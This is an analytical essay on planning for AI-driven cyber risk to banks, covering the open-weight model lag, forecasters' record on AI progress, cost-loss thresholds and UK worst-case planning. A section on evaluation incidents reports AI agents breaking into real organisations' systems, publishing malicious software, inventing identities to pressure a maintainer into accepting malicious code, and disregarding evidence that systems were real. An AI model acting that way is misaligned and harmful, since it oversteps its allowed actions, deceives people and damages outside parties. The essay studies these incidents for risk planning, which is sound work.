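Many plans for dealing with AI-driven cyberattacks rely on open-weight models staying months behind closed ones, which would give banks a warning period. A key assumptions check shows that this depends on at least four things.

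The lag between open-weight and closed models has to stay roughly as long as it was. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general capability at four months since January 2026, but its October estimate for cyber abilities was six to seven months. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models have stayed months behind so far, but no particular number of months looks safe to rely on.

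Attackers also may not need the best model. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts don't help if a model can never get past a certain step, and DeepSeek didn't get as far as a closed model released seven months before it. But against a badly defended company, a cheap model with no restraints may be enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

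The plan also assumes that nobody will steal or publish a leading closed model. High-impact, low-probability analysis is useful here. The analysts would suppose that criminals have the best hacking model in the week of its launch, and ask how they got it. An employee might have copied it, a foreign intelligence service might have broken in, or the developer might have decided to release it openly. Early signs would include reports of break-ins at AI companies, or a leading developer announcing that it will publish its next model.

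Finally, the banks have to use the time. If a bank takes two months to get access to the model and three more to approve the spending, a four-month lag is over before the bank has fixed anything.

This check supports a weaker form of the assumption. A planner can use a lag of four to seven months in a central scenario, base the bank's deadlines on four months, and reserve early theft for the severe scenario. The planner should repeat the check whenever a new measurement comes out, since AISI's estimate changed by two or three months within about a year.

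### When tests reached real systems

People who design tests also make assumptions, and in 2026 some of these were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises. Anthropic believed the exercises were not connected to the internet, and told the models so, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it.

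Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first review had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The assumption that the exercises were sealed off had therefore been wrong for about half a year before anyone noticed.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the systems they reached were part of a simulation. By September, it thought the models had disregarded evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. None of its pre-release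 tests had combined mixed signals about whether an exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

Other developers had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's testing partner mistakenly gave a model internet access. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during tests.

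AISI's mistake was different, because it had allowed internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents needed the internet to download tools, and that staff had not expected them to use it against real people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the exercise. One invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced", which is the same mistake a planner makes by keeping last year's plausibility boundary.

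A record with no break-ins would not have reassured the designers much. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, someone who checked 1,000 runs would have had at most a 4 percent chance of seeing one. AISI's rate was about 8 percent, but under different conditions and mostly with one model, so neither rate is a good estimate for the next exercise.

These incidents make it much easier to defend a scenario in which an AI agent damages an outside company without anyone intending an attack. They give less support to a scenario like RAND's Robot Insurgency. The models were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, although AISI found that one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents used.

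Planners shouldn't count on newer models to behave better. In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Claude models. But in September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Before an exercise with AI agents starts, someone outside the design team should list the assumptions its safety depends on and try to disprove each one. The list would include whether the agents can reach the internet, whether they have been told which systems are off limits, and who can stop them. AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. A bank whose testers wanted to use AI agents in a TIBER-EU test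 would need at least as much protection, because the agents would be working inside its live systems from the start.

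## Have forecasters underestimated AI progress?

A planner who sets the plausibility boundary by probability assumes that forecasters' probabilities are about right. If forecasters routinely underestimate AI, a sensible cut-off will exclude events that later happen. Several groups have scored old predictions about AI and found that forecasters repeatedly underestimated how well models would do on tests, but had a much more mixed record on AI's effects in the rest of the world.

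### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions.

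Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and several got full marks a year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

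| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants gave a range of possible scores for each benchmark. The chance of any exact score would be tiny, so the first three rows must show the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. The MATH and MMLU forecasts were for 2024, about two years ahead, and the olympiad figure covers about three years, so none of the figures is an annual probability.

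An event given a 9 percent chance should happen about one time in eleven, so its happening doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was wrong. But outcomes should land above a good forecaster's expectations about as often as below them, so figures like these should average around 50 percent. The superforecasters' four figures average 9.7 percent, and the experts' average 24.6 percent.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress don't simply reflect doubt about new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, superforecasters about 30-fold and experts 60-fold. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their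 forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may partly reflect this general optimism rather than a better understanding of AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. The typical forecaster in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat that rule. A planner with money for an expert panel should therefore draw the trend line first, then ask the panel why the future would depart from it.

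### What a cut-off would have excluded

If a planner in 2022 had excluded every outcome to which the superforecasters gave less than a 10 percent chance, the planner would have left out two of the three benchmark results, MATH and MMLU, and the gold medal. Using the experts' forecasts instead, the planner would have left out only the gold medal. Keeping the superforecasters' forecasts but halving the cut-off to 5 percent would also have reduced the exclusions from three to one. At 2 percent, the planner would have excluded nothing with either group's forecasts.

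Stress-test designers usually use annual probabilities, which are lower than multi-year ones. If the chance of a gold medal was the same in each of the three years, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent comes to about 0.8 percent a year, and the experts' 8.6 percent to about 3 percent. A planner with a cut-off of 1 percent a year would have excluded the medal based on the superforecasters' estimate but included it based on the experts'. The superforecasters' MATH and MMLU estimates come to 3 to 5 percent a year, so the planner would have included those results.

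A low cut-off therefore protects a planner against a good deal of forecasting error, but applying it to every subject is expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute found that always predicting "no change" did well, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A planner who prepared for all of those events would have wasted most of the money.

### Four surprises or one?

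The four AI results look like overwhelming evidence of bias only if the questions were independent. All four fell in the top 20.1 percent of what superforecasters expected. If the forecasts were unbiased, the chance of that would be about 1 in 600 (0.201⁴) for independent questions and about 1 in 5 for results that always rose and fell together. For the experts, all four fell in the top 43.5 percent, and the corresponding chances are 1 in 28 and nearly 1 in 2.

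The second answer in each pair is probably closer to the truth. A better language model tends to score higher on every test. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that, as of June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU and a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics held the record on MATH. So the tournament is good evidence that forecasters in 2022 underestimated the next generation of language models, but weak evidence that they would underestimate the generation after that. It provides hardly any evidence that the experts were biased.

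When forecasting questions are correlated, a planner who underestimates one new model will wrongly exclude several scenarios at once.

### Forecasts that were close, or too fast

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of whom worked in or studied AI and expected it to advance quickly.

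| Test | What it covers | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

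Of the five median forecasts, two were almost exact, one was too high, and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47. Some forecasters had called the test hard without checking how fast scores were rising. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores for fear of making their models look dangerous. Because this second group was wrong about what companies would publish, the 20-point error somewhat overstates how badly forecasters judged the models' capabilities.

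The median forecasts for the benchmarks were roughly right, but the forecasters were unusually bullish about AI. The organisers recruited them through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A more typical group would probably have guessed too low, so the results don't show that forecasters in general can predict AI progress.

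A scenario can also be too fast. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best reached 74.5 percent. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. At these rates, an event that the scenario placed one year after publication would arrive after 16 to 18 months.

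The score for the time-horizon prediction depends on which version of the prediction one uses. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the group's model, but only 66 percent of the pace in the graph the group had published, which contained an error. Someone could cite the first figure to show that *AI 2027* was right, or the second to show that it was hype. For a stress scenario, a forecast that is a few months too early does little harm, because the preparations will still be needed soon.

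Older surveys don't show a clear bias either. In 2016, Katja Grace's team asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On milestones whose dates had come up, the researchers scored 0.21. Stretching all their timelines by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. Their dates were therefore about right on average, though their score was only a little better than that of someone who always answered 50 percent.

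### The misses of 2025 and 2026

More recent evaluations of forecasts found larger errors, nearly all of them underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts from different groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

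Todd, who writes about AI and had been more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd hadn't expected a score of 97 percent until 2030. Before Todd made this forecast, the AI Digest's participants had correctly predicted a score of 40 percent for the end of 2025.

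Todd blames two mistakes. One was assuming that progress would fall between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when it stayed on the faster one. The other was treating every percentage point on a test as an equal step. On a steady trend, going from 2 to 4 percent can take as long as going from 10 to 20. Scores above 50 percent can't double, but a planner can compare odds instead. FrontierMath scores went from 40 to 94 percent, which multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 23. That describes the change much better than "54 points" does.

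The most extreme miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd, an unusually bullish forecaster, had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, so even a planner who used that estimate would have excluded it with a 10 percent cut-off.

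These cases are all famous surprises, so they can't show how often forecasters are surprised. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI and gives a different answer. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal, came true on time. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

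Five hand-picked predictions prove very little, and marking them as hits or misses treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. Still, the ledger is compatible with Todd's results. People who attract attention with bold claims tend to predict progress too early, while large panels tend to predict it too late. Since planners mostly consult panels, the panels' error is the one that matters for a plausibility boundary.

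The best protection against selection is to choose the questions in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's answers from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

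A reader pointed out in a comment that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12 to 62 percent, so that rate may not have been far above 14 percent. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best score anyone would record, and small tests produce some high scores by luck. But this score is much weaker evidence about capability than the FrontierMath result.

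### A virology test that models had nearly passed

Forecasters made one underestimate that would have changed which scenarios a government prepared for. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to virologists and models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists within months of the survey.

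The experts had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if a model matched the top team on the test. A planner with a cut-off of 1 percent a year would have excluded the epidemic based on the first estimate but included it based on the second. The scenario would cross the cut-off once the experts learned that a condition they had expected to be met in the 2030s already had been, even if their views on biology stayed the same.

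This kind of mistake is easy to miss because the 0.3 percent looks like an estimate only about epidemics, but it also depends on a forecast about AI. A planner can guard against it by asking forecasters for the risk with and without the capability, as the researchers did, and then testing current models for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help with practical laboratory work, which a written test doesn't measure. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The trial gave them reason to reverse part of the increase that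 the written test had justified. There is therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's knowledge of biology, but only weak evidence that they underestimated what people can do with that knowledge.

### Do forecasters correct after a miss?

The best early evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress comes from forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 through the platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022, and models reached 50.3 percent. This bias would hardly matter to planners if it disappeared after one bad result, because they could wait for the next round of forecasts.

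Some forecasters then adjusted. Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following year, and the results fell near the middle of them, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd at Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. But the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's range, even though Steinhardt had publicly warned that its forecast looked too low.

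Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also reacted late. In their first round, they gave only a 5 percent chance that models would score above 55 percent on MATH by 2024. The Minerva model had just raised the record from 7 to 50 percent, but they seem not to have known about it. The AI experts may have done better mainly because they knew about recent results, not because they had better judgement. If so, a planner could narrow the gap between the groups by giving forecasters an up-to-date list of results before they answer.

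The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from Steinhardt's experiment that machine learning researchers improved in the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. This summarizes the scores fairly, but different people took part in different years. Steinhardt thinks experts who register a forecast may be more likely to be right than those who don't, and that a formal question with a small prize makes people more careful than casual conversation does.

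Expert surveys have the same problem. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Grace's team repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 with the same wording, but only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had taken part before, so a change in the median could mean that researchers had learned something or that different researchers had answered.

The date of a forecast matters just as much. The Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021) shows a community forecast of 95 percent and a result of 94.8 percent. The question stayed open until 1 January 2025, so forecasters could have matched the result by copying scores that developers had already published.

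The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more useful here because it surveys the same people more than once. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On the scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. But three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level.

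Those changes are small for a nine-month period that included Mythos Preview's launch. The panel's time-horizon forecasts suggest why. When the survey began in April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original figure. Before the survey closed, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

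The same panel did not expect models to manage eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean that the horizon doubled only every 29 to 39 months. Experts apparently continued the old trend through the end of 2026 and then assumed that it would slow sharply. They may have had reasons, such as limits on computing power, or may have thought that tasks "requiring 8 hours or more" meant something harder than an eight-hour horizon. But a planner given these two answers should ask the panel what it expects to slow progress so much in 2027. Superforecasters said 2028, two years earlier than the experts.

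The panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence look cautious too. The definition was demanding, since AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if so. Superforecasters gave a date of 2047. The institute published no earlier answers to this question, so it is unclear whether anyone's date had changed.

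A stress scenario depends more on the early end of that range than on the median. The experts gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it did, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Together these imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039, or roughly 1.7 percent a year if the chance stayed constant. So even forecasters who put AGI in the middle of the century give it a yearly chance above a 1 percent cut-off.

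Todd did adjust, and dates the change to the end of 2025, after which the forecasts became more accurate. Forecasters can evidently learn from a miss, but not reliably, and panels seem to learn more slowly than the models improve.

### Test scores and everything else

Forecasts show much less bias when evaluations cover more than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, paid Metaculus in 2019 to run a tournament on AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each of 69 results fell within its predicted range. If the forecasts were unbiased, the results should be spread evenly across these ranges, and taken together they were.

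The overall figure combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Prieto warns that some of these questions had little to do with AI progress. One, for example, was about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI had far less commercial use.

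Revenue has since become the clearest exception outside the tests. The AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure, which Epoch AI calculates explains only a small part of the error. Even the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have produced only $19.2 billion from the correct start of $6.4 billion. Todd reports that superforecasters in 2026 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies looks too high.

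The AI Digest's participants overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

That last success is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because someone who predicts "no large effect" every year will be right until a large effect occurs. The record gives no reason to think that economists have underestimated job losses, but it also can't show that their forecasts would be accurate after a large capability jump.

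The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress is strongest in mathematics, where forecasters with very different views expected milestones years or decades later than they came. The evidence is mixed in programming, where models beat expectations on time horizons and LiveCodeBench Pro but fell short on SWE-bench Verified. A planner who raised every programming forecast by as much as forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath would often overestimate progress.

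For cyber attacks, which matter most in the payments scenarios, the evidence suggests underestimation but is thin, consisting mainly of the Cybench result and forecasts about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The AI Digest's participants gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber rating from low to medium in 2025, which it did. They gave only a 30 percent chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Both ratings depend partly on how the company interprets its own rules. None of this evidence covers forecasts of successful attacks or payment outages, so it gives planners good grounds for raising their estimate of capability but no basis for correcting their estimate of damage.

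## Setting the line and moving it

A planner who has estimated a scenario's likelihood still has to decide whether it is likely enough to spend money preparing for. A single cut-off, such as 1 percent a year, is convenient but ignores what the preparation costs. Weather forecasters have a better rule, which takes that cost into account.

### The cost-loss rule

A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can pay to heat the orchard or risk losing the crop. If p is the probability of the event, C the cost of protection and L the loss it would avoid, protection is worthwhile when:

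p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

*Predictability and economic value* traces this rule to work by Ångström in 1922. A measure that costs £2 million and would avoid £500 million of losses pays for itself on average if the probability of the event is above 2/500, or 0.4 percent. The probability has to cover the same period as the cost. If the £2 million buys five years of protection, the threshold is 0.4 percent over five years, or about 0.08 percent a year.

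*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, notes that this ratio can vary a lot between users, so some should act on a small chance of severe weather and others only when it is nearly certain. The ratio also varies between measures against the same event. A £50,000 exercise that would avoid a £25 million loss breaks even if the event has a probability of 0.2 percent, while a £40 million standby system that would avoid an £800 million loss breaks even at 5 percent. If the probability is 1 percent, the exercise is worth its cost and the standby system isn't. The plausibility boundary therefore differs between measures, and a committee can't decide whether a scenario is plausible enough to act on without knowing what each measure would cost and how much loss it would avoid.

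Some measures help in several scenarios, and the planner should add up the benefits. Suppose the £2 million measure would prevent £500 million in losses in an AI attack with a probability of 0.2 percent, and £300 million in a power failure with a probability of 0.5 percent. It would save £1 million on average from the first scenario and £1.5 million from the second, so it is worth its cost only when the planner counts both, for a total of £2.5 million.

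The rule minimises average costs over many decisions, which suits the fruit grower better than a bank that one bad loss could ruin. Suppose a bank has £1 billion of capital and its owners regard every halving of that capital as equally bad. They should pay £2 million to avoid a £500 million loss if its probability is above 0.29 percent, whereas the simple rule sets the threshold at 0.4 percent. For a £900 million loss, the threshold would be 0.09 percent instead of 0.22 percent.

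### Unknown probabilities and unlimited losses

Experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred or more. Suppose half of them put it at 2 percent and half at 0.01 percent, and the planner thinks either camp is equally likely to be right. The probability to use is the ordinary average, about 1 percent, so the £2 million measure is worth buying. The geometric mean, a common way to summarise a group's estimates, is 0.14 percent, and at that probability the measure would not be worth buying. The geometric mean describes the typical expert's view reasonably well, but it gives too little weight to the possibility that the worried half is right.

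A planner who can't say how much to trust each camp can still use the break-even probability. They only have to judge whether they have good reason to think the jump's probability is below 0.4 percent. For most AI jumps, that much confidence would be hard to justify.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If someone claims that the £2 million measure would avoid £500 trillion of losses, the measure is worth buying even at odds of one in 250 million, and anyone can invent a scenario with a still larger loss. A planner can avoid most of this problem by counting only the losses that the measure would really prevent, which for a spare payment system excludes human extinction. With a fixed budget, it also makes sense to rank measures by p × L / C, so that measures for speculative scenarios are compared with measures for ordinary ones.

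This doesn't help when the avoidable loss has no clear upper limit. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses with very fat tails, the average loss is α/(α − 1) times the smallest one, where a lower α means a fatter tail. The average is three times the smallest loss if α is 1.5 and 11 times if α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. A few dozen past cyber losses are too few to show whether α is 1.1 or 1.5, so it is better to set the damage first, for instance at a five-day outage, and calculate with that.

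### Correcting for past misses

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes users who take a forecast "at face value", comparing its probability with their cost-loss ratio without checking how reliable it is. Forecasters have often underestimated AI capabilities, so a planner shouldn't use their probabilities without checking how reliable they are.

The planner checks a forecaster by looking at where past outcomes fell in the forecast ranges, as Prieto did with the Metaculus results. If most fell in the top half, the forecasts were too low and the planner should shift the next one up. If too many fell at both ends, the forecasts were too narrow and the planner should widen the next one. Weather services do this routinely, and *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) applies such corrections to forecasts of how hot it will feel. But weather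 services have new outcomes every day, while an AI planner may have five in total.

Suppose a team has forecast the yearly growth of the time horizon five times. The outcomes differed from its median forecasts by +0.3, +1.2, +0.8, −0.2 and +1.4 doublings, an average of +0.7. It now forecasts two doublings for next year with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a chosen shift b, the planner can set the new standard deviation to the typical distance of the past errors eᵢ from that shift:

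s = √[average of (eᵢ − b)²]

The table shows how each correction changes the chances of a very fast year and a very slow one, assuming a normal distribution.

| Correction | Median | Standard deviation | Chance of four or more doublings | Chance of less than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Widen only | 2.0 | 0.91 | 1.4% | 14% |
| Shift by half the average error, and widen | 2.35 | 0.68 | 0.8% | 2.4% |
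| Shift by the whole average error, and widen | 2.7 | 0.59 | 1.3% | 0.2% |

All three corrections raise the chance of a fast year from about one in 32,000 to around 1 percent, so a planner with a break-even probability of 0.4 percent doesn't need to decide which is best. A distribution with fatter tails would raise that chance further. The corrections differ much more on the chance of a slow year. Shifting by the whole average error reduces it almost to zero, and five errors are far too few to support that.

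If one new model caused several of the errors, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A planner who suspects this can count those errors as one, or check the effect of dropping the largest. Without the +1.4, the average error falls from 0.7 to about 0.5. Shifting the line by only half the average error also roughly allows for this, and seems the best default for a record this short.

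The planner should also correct only the kind of forecast that went wrong. Misses on mathematics tests, for example, are no reason to raise an estimate of financial damage. Forecasters who have learned from their misses will already have raised their own numbers, so correcting their new forecasts for the old errors would count those errors twice.

### Robust decision making

Some planners prefer not to depend on forecasts. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast. Lempert instead proposes testing each plan against a very large number of plausible futures, finding the conditions in which it fails, and improving it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend this method when people don't know or can't agree on the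 probabilities. One application is long-term water planning, which Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) describe as increasingly difficult because rivers and rainfall seem to be departing from their recent past. AI planners also have to work with past data that may be a poor guide to the future.

A small example shows how a planner can compare plans without probabilities. Each figure is a plan's cost plus the losses it fails to prevent, in millions of pounds. Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for a given future.

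| Plan | AI stalls | Trend continues | Capability jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software repairs | 5 | 45 | 505 | 425 |
| Separate copy of the accounts | 10 | 20 | 110 | 30 |
| Full standby system | 60 | 60 | 80 | 55 |

The copy of the accounts is never far from the best choice. It also has the lowest average cost for any probability of a jump between about 1.3 and 57 percent, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. A team that couldn't agree whether a jump had a 5 or a 40 percent chance could therefore buy the copy without settling the disagreement.

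Defenders of probability can reasonably reply that the choice of plan now depends on which futures are included, much as it used to depend on the probabilities. Suppose someone adds a future in which an attack destroys the copies too, so that the three plans cost 905, 910 and 160. The copy's largest regret rises to 750, and the standby system becomes the best choice, even if the added future has a one-in-a-million chance. The planner needs a plausibility boundary to exclude that future.

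Robust decision making is a very good way to find out what would make a plan fail, but it doesn't replace the plausibility boundary. Kwakkel and Haasnoot's *Supporting DMDU* breaks robust decision making and similar methods into common building blocks, and a planner can use the search for failures without the regret rule. The planner can then use probabilities to help decide how much each failure matters.

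### Britain's reasonable worst case

Before Covid-19, the British government planned for each type of emergency around one "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains that a scenario had to reach a threshold of likelihood and be representative of the risk. Infectious diseases had two scenarios. The 2019 versions assumed that pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people and that a new disease other than influenza would kill 200.

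There was no scenario between the two, although the first figure is 4,100 times the second. The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Its expert committee had called such an event likely, but said it couldn't estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. Planners treated influenza as representative of all pandemics, so nobody prepared separately for a coronavirus that could spread as widely. The Inquiry called this a fundamental error, because SARS and the related disease MERS had made such an outbreak foreseeable.

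The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions. The new-disease scenario assumed that contact tracing would contain the outbreak, while the influenza scenario left out countermeasures. As a result, planners prepared to cope with mass illness and gave little thought to preventing it. An AI scenario can go wrong in the same way if one version assumes that banks repair their software quickly, another doesn't, and nobody records the difference.

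The Inquiry wants planners to give less weight to likelihood and consider a wider range of scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, objected that nobody can plan for everything and that the unit didn't have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. She is right that planners have to choose among scenarios, and they would have no way to do so if they ignored likelihood altogether. But one extra scenario, for a coronavirus that contact tracing might slow, would not have been a great burden.

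The low likelihood of a pandemic wouldn't have been a good reason to refuse it either. A 2018 briefing for the health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3 percent a year, and deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. Suppose better contact tracing would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, or 7,500, and the government valued each at £2 million. The measure would have been worth up to 0.03 × 7,500 × £2 million, or £450 million a year. That estimate is too high, because the 3 percent covers pandemics of any severity. But if a typical pandemic killed a tenth as many people, the measure would still have been worth £45 million a year.

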